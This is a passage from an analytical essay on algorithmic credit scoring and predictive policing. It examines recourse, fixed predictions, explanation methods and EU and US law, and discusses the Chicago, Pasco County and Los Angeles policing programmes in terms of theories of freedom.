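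This result is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's, because a score can be too generous to a group on average and still be unreliable for its individual members. A Black applicant with little credit history who is very likely to repay gains nothing from the platform's leniency if the lender turns her down. The audit also had to infer race and gender from names and addresses, and it tested prices rather than refusals, so it does not show whether the platform refused the right people.

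### A refusal that nothing can change

Someone refused a loan may want to know what would change the decision. A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change to her data that would have produced a different result, such as an extra £2,000 in savings. But the change may be impossible, since she cannot become younger or erase a past default. She has *recourse* only if she can reverse the decision by changing things within her control. This differs from contestation, in which she challenges the decision as it stands.

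Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, developed a way to check this. They first write down the rules that limit how a person's data can change. For example, her age can only rise, and if she adds two years to her account history, she must also grow two years older. The changes these rules permit form her *action set*, A(x), where x is her present data. Applying each permitted change, a, gives her *reachable set*:

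R(x) = {x + a : a is in A(x)}

The next step is to run the lender's model on every version of her in this set. She has recourse if the model approves at least one of them, and a *fixed prediction* if it refuses them all. The check has to cover the whole set, because a partial search that finds no approval doesn't prove that there is none.

The woman who needed a loan to buy a van for her business, whom we'll call Rosa, is 63 and has applied to this lender before. The lender's model uses only these two facts. Kothari and colleagues invented the following figures for 150 past borrowers.

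| Applied before? | 60 or over? | Defaulted | Repaid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 25 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 11 | 25 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 12 | 25 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 27 | 15 | Refuse |

No rule based on these two facts would make fewer mistakes. Refusing everyone in the last group turns away 15 people who would repay, but approving them all would mean lending to 27 who wouldn't. The lender could truthfully tell Rosa, who is in this group, that it would have approved her if she had been under 60 or had never applied before. She can't change either fact, so her reachable set contains only her present self, and the model will refuse her for as long as the lender uses it.

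Models built from real data can also make fixed predictions. Kothari and colleagues trained three kinds of model on 5,842 public credit records released by FICO, an American scoring company. Between 22.2 and 31.3 per cent of the people these models refused had no recourse. The two most accurate kinds performed about equally well, but one gave fixed predictions to 22.3 per cent of the people it refused and the other to 31.3 per cent. A lender choosing between them could have spared some people a permanent refusal with almost no loss of accuracy.

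These are research models, and the results depend on how the researchers set them up. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), a later study of the same records, found fixed predictions for 53.1 per cent of refused applicants, compared with 22.3 per cent in the earlier study with the same kind of model. Both studies counted only limits that apply to everyone. A carer who cannot work longer hours may be unable to change the decision even if the check finds that a higher income would help her, so the true share for any given model is probably higher.

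Checking past applicants one by one can also miss people who have not applied yet, so *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) searches for groups, such as men aged 21 to 25, in which nobody could ever be approved. In one credit dataset, this was true of 18.3 per cent of the 715 groups tested. In the FICO records, checking only the people in the training data wrongly cleared 37.4 per cent of all the groups tested. Each of these wrongly cleared groups contained at least one possible applicant who could never be approved. The method usually takes seconds and needs no personal records, so a regulator could use it before a lender introduces a model. At present it works only for fairly simple models.

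### True reasons that do not help

American lenders must tell the people they refuse the main reasons for the decision. Cheon and colleagues explain that many lenders choose these reasons with software, such as LIME or SHAP, that ranks facts about the applicant by how much each contributed to the result. They tested such explanations, each listing four facts, on a simple model of the FICO records. In 92.7 per cent of the LIME explanations and 77.3 per cent of the SHAP ones, the applicant could not have won approval by changing just one of the listed facts.

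Fixed predictions are only part of the problem. Of the people the model refused, 22.2 per cent could do nothing to change the result, 36.8 per cent would have had to change at least two facts together, and 41 per cent could have succeeded by changing one. For this last group, the software often failed to list the fact that mattered. Leaving facts that nobody can change, such as age, off the list is not enough either. In one of Cheon and colleagues' examples, savings of 60,000 get younger applicants approved but make no difference to anyone aged 60 or over. An older applicant who read that her savings were too low could spend years building them up without improving her chances.

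A lender can name the right fact and still mislead an applicant by not saying how far to change it, or in which direction. One applicant in a second dataset was using 99 per cent of her available credit. The model would have approved her at 66 per cent, refused her at 55 and approved her again at 50. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100 and could have got the loan only by earning at least 581 less.

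Cheon and colleagues propose listing facts by their *responsiveness score*, the share of possible changes to a single fact that would lead to approval. Suppose a borrower has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her if she had two loans or none, but not if she had one. Two of the three possible changes work, so the number of loans scores ⅔. Finding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1. Her age scores 0 because no possible change to it would lead to approval.

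They also suggest that lenders withhold these explanations from people with fixed predictions and alert developers or regulators instead. This would spare Rosa some false hope, but it seems a mistake to tell her nothing. Cheon and colleagues note that reasons also help people spot errors in their records and signs of discrimination. It would be better to give her the reasons and tell her plainly that nothing she does will change the result.

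### Is recourse a real opportunity?

Some changes that raise a person's chances of approval are good for her even if she is refused again. If Rosa pays off a debt, she is better able to repay a new one, and she has more money each month whether or not she gets the van. Other changes affect only the record. In another of Cheon and colleagues' examples, an applicant could get approved either by changing her monthly income or by having more than one line of credit. Opening a second credit card might get her approved without making her any more likely to repay, and she could then default on a loan she should not have taken.

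*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) reviews an argument from 2021 that counterfactual explanations show people what would need to be different, but not how to make the change. Good advice on how to do that depends on knowing what causes people to repay. If people with several credit lines have repaid more often only because they had steadier jobs, then someone who opens another line will look like a better borrower without becoming more likely to repay. This advice also hurts the lender, because once enough people follow it, having several lines will no longer be a sign of a steady job.

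Advice that takes three years to follow is also of little use to Rosa if she needs the van this spring. During those three years the lender may replace its model, so she could meet the old target and still be refused. A lender could deal with this by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, as shops do with quotations.

Recourse seems acceptable if the change a lender requires bears on repayment and the borrower can challenge a rule that does not. A republican might object that even recourse that works trains people to please whoever holds the power, and that a borrower who arranges her accounts to suit a lender looks rather like the woman who flatters her partner to keep the peace. But people also study to pass a driving test, and nobody thinks examiners dominate them for that reason, because the test meets similar conditions. It checks something that matters to other people's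 safety, its rules are public, and a learner can complain if an examiner breaks them.

For people with little credit history, the most useful form of recourse may be a chance to provide better evidence. Kothari and colleagues point out that lenders learn who repays only from the people they approve, so applicants who can do nothing to change a refusal never get to prove the model wrong. A small first loan would let some of them do so. The lender would lose money on those who defaulted, but it would also learn something it could not learn from its existing data.

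### The law in Europe

A borrower who wants an explanation first has to find someone responsible for giving it. The lender may not know how a credit agency computed her score, and the agency may say that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed much of this gap in responsibility in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. According to Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR*, producing a score is itself such a decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it. The agency then has duties to the borrower even though it did not refuse her the credit. The ruling may not apply when a lender treats the score as one consideration among several.

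In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what the explanation must contain, in the case of the €10 phone contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which ran the credit check, had not told the customer enough about how it assessed her. The court held that such a company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

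The court also said it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the change need not be one the person can make. Telling Rosa that she would have got the loan at age 59 might satisfy the court without giving her any recourse.

The AI Act will add duties for credit scoring, which it classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it requires vendors to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and design their systems so that people can oversee them. Lenders must assign competent staff to that oversight, tell applicants they are using such a system, and assess its effects on fundamental rights. Cheon and colleagues also mention Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions. None of these rules requires a lender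 to leave applicants a way to change the result.

Most of these duties do not apply yet because an amending law, in force since 27 July (Cooley, 2026), postponed them. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the rules for the category that includes credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. The same law gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). This could make it easier to find errors like the one that affected women in Coots and colleagues' audit.

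### The law in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, however they reached the decision. But a lender can comply by listing true reasons that are no use to the applicant.

Protection against disparate impact has weakened. The regulation implementing the Act had included an "effects test" for it since 1977, but on 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule removing the test, effective 21 July. The bureau holds that the Act never covered unintentional effects. The consumer group NCLC replies that Congress, the courts and regulators had agreed for fifty years that it did. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. The rule also puts new limits on special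 credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

KPMG (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact have not changed, so mortgage applicants keep more protection than personal loan applicants. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules and predicts lawsuits that could take years.

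The change matters for platforms like the one Coots and colleagues audited, where women seem to have paid too much because of an unintentional error. Under the old test, they could have argued that the higher prices were unlawful unless the lender could justify them by creditworthiness. The bureau no longer recognises that argument. Yet the most direct correction, adding gender to the model, is still illegal because it would deliberately treat women and men differently.

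### An accurate refusal and an unreliable one

Suppose a lender refuses van loans to two more people. Marta has a long credit record, which shows that she could not keep up the payments. June has little credit history but would have repaid the loan in full. The lender sends each of them an honest letter about the refusal.

The lender has manipulated neither of them. Even if June's letter lists reasons that would not help her, the lender has probably been careless rather than manipulative, since it is not trying to steer her. It would be manipulating her if it deliberately chose reasons that played on her anxiety to sell her a costly "credit-building" card. Apart from such cases, a ban on manipulation does not distinguish a good score from a bad one.

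A defender of negative liberty will also struggle to distinguish the two refusals. The lender has withheld the same help from Marta and June, and the dealer will stop either of them from driving the van away. The lender's accuracy doesn't change how much freedom they lack. It may affect whether the lender is to blame, particularly if it knew that its scores were inaccurate for people with little credit history and did nothing about it.

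For a republican, accuracy matters less than control. If Marta can see the rule, correct her record and get an independent review, she has little reason to fear the lender, even though she will still be refused. June needs those checks more, because there is a mistake to find. But reviewing her file may not reveal it, since every entry could be correct. She would also need to be able to submit new evidence, such as years of rent payments, and have someone consider it. Rosa also needs to be able to challenge the rule itself, because she can't correct or improve anything in her own record.

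The capability approach shows the difference between Marta's and June's cases most clearly. June has lost a real opportunity to run her business. Marta has lost much less, because with a loan she could not repay, she might have lost the van, her savings and her chance of borrowing again. She may still need help to earn a living, but a grant or a cheaper van would help her more than this loan. Her refusal is more troubling if landlords and employers use the same score. It may be some evidence that she would fall behind with the rent, but it is poor evidence of how well she would do a job. An employer who rejects her because of it could deny her the income she needs to become a better risk.

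## What does police prediction do to people who are never charged?

People don't apply to be on a police list, as they do for a job or a loan. Liberals can disagree about whether an employer or lender interferes with someone by turning her down, but they agree that a police stop is interference. Because the police act for the state, a woman they stop also can't go to a competitor, as she could if a bank refused her. A court can examine their evidence if they charge her, but if they only watch her, stop her or keep calling at her home, perhaps nobody outside the force will ever ask for their reasons.

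R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a think-tank review from July 2026, describes two main kinds of police prediction: place-based programs, which forecast where and when crimes will happen, and person-based programs, which forecast who will commit crimes or fall victim to them. A forecast about a street corner affects whoever is there during the shift, and people who live elsewhere can avoid it by taking another road, but a forecast about a person applies to her wherever she goes.

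### How a record becomes a patrol

Police can only make predictions from the crimes they know about. In 2022, American victims reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes, according to official figures cited in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023).

A place-based program that police tested in Los Angeles divides the map into small boxes. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the formula it uses to estimate the rate of crime in each box:

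rate = μ + the sum of θω × e^(−ωd) over all past crimes in the box

Here μ is the box's usual rate, and d is the number of days since a given crime. Each recorded crime initially raises the rate by θω, and the effect fades at a speed that depends on ω.

Suppose two boxes each have a usual rate of 0.02 crimes a day, and each recorded crime adds 0.03, an amount that halves every week. Officers record two drug offences in the first box, so its rate rises to 0.02 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.08. People in the second box used just as many drugs, but no officer was there to record it, so its rate stays at 0.02. The program sends a patrol to the first box. Without new records, that box's rate would fall to 0.05 after a week, but if the patrol then makes one drug arrest, the rate returns to 0.08 and the program sends the patrol back.

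In a 2016 study described by the AI Incident Database, Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed drug crime data from Oakland, California, into a predictive policing program. The program would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys suggest that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. This was a simulation, so no officer acted on the results.

Brantingham and colleagues point out that most place-based programs use crimes reported by the public, such as burglary, rather than arrests. That weakens the feedback loop, because patrols do not usually lead residents to report more burglaries. But the records can still be uneven. The Markup cites a 2012 government report that found Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely than others to report crimes to the police.

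### Chicago's list

Person-based programs can single someone out for much less than a crime. Suppose Chicago police arrested a young man called Leo with a friend who was later murdered. In the first version of the city's Strategic Subjects List, this would have given Leo a *first-degree link* to a homicide victim. If he had instead been arrested with someone who had been arrested with the victim, he would have had a second-degree link. The model counted each person's links over five years, giving more weight to recent ones, and estimated how much more likely they were than others to be murdered. It used no other information, so Leo could get a high score without ever hurting anyone.

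Staff at headquarters reviewed the scoring results and changed some of the names. Each district was supposed to get the names of its twenty highest scorers, plus anyone with the maximum score, and its commander then decided what to do about them.

In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the list for the research organisation RAND. The list contained 426 people when it began in March 2013. The police were unwilling to choose names at random, so the evaluators compared these people with others who had similar ages, arrest records and links to victims but were not on the list. After a year, the people on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to have been shot or killed. Only 3 of the city's 405 murder victims had been on it. Murders fell slightly across the city, but they had been falling before the list existed.

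The list did bring more police attention. Saunders and colleagues estimated that people on it were 39 per cent more likely than similar people to have recorded contact with the police. They were not significantly more likely to be arrested during the year, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That last figure is based on nine people from the list and five from the matched group. Chicago's police said that officers checked the list for suspects after a shooting, so it may have helped them solve crimes. This also meant that people the model had identified as possible victims came under suspicion as offenders.

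A feedback loop was also possible here, since arresting Leo with another friend could create a new link. But an ordinary encounter with an officer didn't affect his score. There was little evidence of a loop in the pilot, though one year of data on 426 people can't rule one out.

The evaluation is good evidence that this list, used in this way, did not protect the people on it. It is weaker evidence of what a better plan could have achieved, because Chicago hardly had a plan. Commanders did not mention the list in more than two-thirds of the management presentations that the researchers observed, and most districts only told officers to make contact with the people on it. The developers later said that 29 per cent of the 400 people whom a newer version ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If so, the newer version was much better at forecasting, but better forecasting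 would not by itself protect anyone. Chicago's police stopped using the list in late 2019.

### Pasco County's visits

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used a simple program to list "prolific offenders", many of them under 18, and sent deputies to their homes. The *Tampa Bay Times* counted more than 12,500 such visits. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) describes how deputies looked for reasons to fine the families, such as long grass, missing house numbers or unvaccinated pets. Wilson was writing for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that sued the sheriff on behalf of four residents, but much of the evidence comes from the office's own emails and videos. In one email, a deputy described the aim as making people on the list leave the area or go to prison. A colleague boasted of helping to get people evicted from thirteen addresses.

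The office also labelled some schoolchildren "at risk". According to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program That Targeted Students*, a single D in a semester was enough, as were three or four absences in a quarter. Having been the victim of certain crimes also counted. A pupil could work harder at school, but she could not change the fact that she had been assaulted, just as Rosa could not change her age to get her loan.

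In Pettit's terms, the deputies replaced an option. These families could still live at home, but only with visits at odd hours and the risk of a fine for an untidy lawn. The deputies also did this to people not on the list. One deputy told a mother that she was getting citations because her son was on it.

The case ended in December 2024, just before trial. The sheriff's office admitted that the visits to the four residents' homes had gone beyond an ordinary visitor's right to knock on a door, had interfered with their family relationships, and had violated their right to due process. It paid $105,000, according to FOX 13 News' *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*. It also promised never to restart the programme, and a federal court can enforce that promise.

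The sheriff's office still refused to apologise and said that a court had found its written policies constitutional. That is compatible with what it admitted, because lawful policies can lead to unlawful visits. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024) reports that a spokeswoman said in 2022 that the approach reduced crime. Her statement alone is weak evidence that harassing families made anyone safer, because crime can fall during a programme for many other reasons.

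### Boxes on a map

A prediction has very little effect on anyone's options if the police ignore it. The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica, formerly PredPol, made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Each was for one type of crime in one place during one shift. Fewer than 100 of them, under half a per cent, matched a crime that somebody later reported. The program made about 80 predictions a day, but the Plainfield police never recorded more than 22 crimes in one day.

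Half a per cent is a poor result, but it might still be better than choosing boxes at random, because crimes are rare in any one small area. The Markup's article doesn't make that comparison. The department said it had never used the predictions to direct patrols, although a retired sergeant had praised the product on the company's website. Plainfield dropped the software, and in autumn 2023 *Wired* reported that Geolitica would close at the end of the year.

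If officers had gone to all those boxes, nearly all their visits would have been to places with no reported crime of the predicted type. The criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup, "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there." An officer who expects a robbery may see an ordinary teenager as a suspect. The Markup also cites research in which Black and Latino boys became more distressed after police stops and then more likely to break rules or laws.

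The Los Angeles experiment offers better evidence about what happens when police do follow the map. It ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, which they could patrol when they had time. The map came from either the program or a police analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which.

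Brantingham and colleagues later compared the arrests, adjusting the North Hollywood figures because the program's maps were in use there on fewer days.

| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in program's boxes | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
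| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Arrests roughly doubled in the boxes the program picked, but reported crimes there at least doubled too, because the program picked places with more crime. Total arrests across the divisions did not rise, and the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not change significantly. The program therefore seems to have moved arrests from some streets to others without making the racial pattern of arrests worse.

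That is only partly reassuring, because both groups of officers were following maps of likely crime. The experiment can show that the program's maps were no worse than the analyst's, but not whether such maps are fair. Equal shares can also hide a change in the number of arrests, which matters to residents. In Southwest, officers arrested 71 Black people in the analyst's boxes and 158 in the program's.

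The larger gap is that Brantingham and colleagues did not measure stops or searches, so their study leaves out people whom the police stopped but did not arrest. By their own figure, arrests make up only 1.6 per cent of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public. They think a hidden rise in stops is improbable because it would probably have led to more arrests, which is a reasonable guess but an untested one. According to the AI Incident Database, PredPol's founders carried out the research. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020.

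### Prediction in 2025 and 2026

The best-known police prediction programmes have closed, but police still use prediction. Geolitica's customers moved to patrol software from another company, SoundThinking. In 2025, Amnesty International's UK branch published *Automated Racism*, which found that at least 33 British police forces, almost three-quarters of the total, had used predictive systems. Amnesty argues that these systems breach human rights law. Its count of forces does not measure how often officers stop people because of a predictive system.

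In the United States, prediction now draws on records that have little to do with crime. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quoted an investigation by the news site 404 Media into secretive Border Patrol units. These units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass tips to local police, who then pull over drivers "not suspected of any specific crime". If the officer finds nothing and lets a driver go, she may never learn that her bank records led to the stop, because there will be no trial at which she can ask.

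### What the European Union bans

The EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is "based solely" on profiling that person or assessing their personality. Police may still use AI to support a human judgement about whether someone was involved in a crime, if that judgement already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime.

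The Act's preamble says that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, and this reason for the ban fits the concern with autonomy quite well. Someone who lives by her own values should be able to stay out of trouble through her own actions, and a prediction based on her age, address or debts takes away some of that control.

But the ban does not cover predictions about places unless they involve profiling individuals, and the word "solely" may let police keep a system that combines a profile with other evidence. Even if Chicago and Pasco County had been in Europe, the law might not have stopped either program. Chicago's model predicted murder victims rather than killers, and the Act treats predictions about victims as high-risk but does not ban them. Pasco's program may have been too simple to count as AI, since the Act's definition leaves out software that only applies rules people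 wrote by hand.

Systems the ban doesn't cover can still fall under the Act's high-risk rules, but these rules, like those for credit scoring, will not apply until December 2027. The Act does not apply in Britain, where the human rights group Liberty is campaigning for binding limits. Its *Demand Limits on Police AI* includes a demand that police notify anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision and give them enough information to challenge it.

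### Listed and left alone

Suppose that Leo is on Chicago's list but no officer ever approaches him. This is plausible, since at least forty or so people on the list (just over 10 per cent) had no recorded dealings with the police during the year. Nobody has manipulated Leo, because nobody has tried to influence him, but it is harder to say whether he has lost any freedom.

On Carter's account of negative freedom, whether being on a police prediction list makes a man less free depends on how it affects his chance of being stopped. If the listing raises that chance from 5 to 20 per cent, he is less free all year, even if the police never stop him. If his district's commander never uses the list, his chance stays at 5 per cent and the listing does not reduce his freedom.

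A republican would worry about the list even while it is in the drawer, because the commander can take it out whenever he likes. The police could already call on anybody in the district, but the list gives them a ready excuse to keep calling on Leo. An officer who kept turning up at a neighbour's door might have to explain himself to his sergeant, whereas in Leo's case he could say that Leo was on the list. Leo therefore has less protection from one of the checks that protect everyone else. If officers needed a judge's permission before acting on the list, he would have much less to complain about.

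The two accounts do diverge here, though perhaps less often than the example suggests. Police can take a list out of a drawer after the next shooting, when they need suspects, and Saunders and colleagues heard that Chicago's police used their list this way. The chance that someone will act on a listing is rarely zero, and Leo can't find out what it is. Someone who cares only about interference therefore also has good reason to want limits on such lists.

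Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Some Cases, Some Ground Clearing*, discuss a similar puzzle about Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing his scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The scores may well have made no difference to his sentence. Rubel and colleagues argue that using the program wronged him anyway, because of what we owe people as autonomous agents. If they are right, the police can wrong Leo without doing anything further to him. Leo's position is worse than Loomis's in one respect, since Loomis knew about his scores and could challenge their use in court.

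Telling Leo would give him that chance, but he might then stop seeing old friends in case the police arrested them together, or hesitate to call the police after a robbery. He could still see his friends and call the police, so Carter would not count either option as lost, but both would have become riskier for him. The police might also object that warning people defeats the purpose of watching them. That is a good reason for secrecy while investigating a particular crime, but a poor one for hiding a list of people at risk of being killed.

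A capability theorist would also notice that the police had reason to think Leo was in danger. People on the list died by homicide at a rate of 0.7 per cent in a year, more than 200 times the rate among Chicago residents without a criminal record, although the figure is very rough because it comes from only three deaths. In one district, the commander or her representative responded by visiting people on the list with someone from a charity that arranged services for former offenders. In the other districts, a man whom the police left alone kept his freedom from interference but perhaps was never warned that he was in danger.

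### Do fixed criteria restrain officers?

Supporters of prediction can argue that it protects people from officers' whims. Without a program, an officer with a spare hour decides where to go out of habit or prejudice. A fixed formula at least applies the same test to every street or person, which is the republican argument for preferring rules to officials' discretion.

The programmes offer little support for this argument. In Chicago, headquarters could change the names before the list went out, and commanders had wide discretion afterwards, so the formula controlled only one step. In Los Angeles, the map showed officers where to go but not whom to stop. That may be why replacing the analyst with a program made no measurable difference to the racial pattern of arrests.

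Pasco's criteria were fixed enough, but they served a harmful purpose. When the Institute for Justice (2021) announced its lawsuit, it quoted a former deputy who said deputies were under orders to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue". Limiting officers' discretion over whom to visit doesn't protect people much if officers may do as they like once they arrive. A proper test of the argument would also set rules for the encounter, then count stops and searches with and without the program.

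### The freedom of victims

The best defence of police prediction is that crime limits freedom too. A robber interferes with his victim more plainly than an insurer does with an applicant. A woman who can't safely walk home from a late shift may have to give up the job. On the republican view of freedom, people are unfree if the law leaves them at the mercy of anyone stronger. If patrols prevented ten robberies a year and led to 200 brief stops, a fair assessment would count both.

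The people who benefit from police prediction are often neighbours of the people it burdens, or the same people. Of Chicago's murder victims in the year after the list began, 79 per cent had a criminal record. Someone in Leo's position therefore has a strong interest in effective policing as well as in being left alone.

But the argument works only if prediction prevents crime, since a stop that protects nobody only makes someone less free. R Street Institute says that *hot spots policing*, which concentrates police on the few places with the most crime, has some of the strongest evidence in criminology, while results for prediction are more mixed. It is less clear that a program improves on ordinary crime maps. In the Los Angeles trial, at the average level of patrol, crime fell by 7.4 per cent when officers used areas marked by the program and by 3.5 per cent when they used areas marked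 by an analyst. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, presents the program's advantage as statistically significant. But three years after the trial was published, Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom had helped to run it, wrote that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the program did better.

Even where patrols work, they may not require many stops. Brantingham and colleagues describe the prevailing view that police presence alone removes opportunities for crime, and that the effect lasts for a while after officers leave. If so, a force could protect potential victims while telling its officers not to stop anyone without a reason specific to that person. Protecting victims' freedom is a much better reason to send a patrol car to a dangerous corner than to search whoever is standing there.

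The evidence gives even less support to lists of people. Chicago's list didn't reduce shootings among the people on it, and Pasco's office never had good evidence that its visits prevented crime. But police and charities could use the same kind of forecast to offer help. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, by Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, reports a trial that began in Chicago in 2017 with 2,456 men whom an algorithm or local people had identified as being at high risk. Half were offered an 18-month job with therapy and other support. The predictions were good, with 11 shooting and homicide victimisations in 20 months for every 100 men who didn't get the offer. The programme did not significantly reduce the main measure of serious violence overall, although the men whom outreach workers had referred did better.

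The results are therefore only modestly encouraging, but an offer like this changes how a false alarm affects people. Of the 426 people on Chicago's first list, 29 were involved in a shooting during the following year, either as victims or as people the police arrested. Night visits from deputies would make the other 397 suffer for something that never happened, whereas a job offer would give them one more option, which they could turn down.
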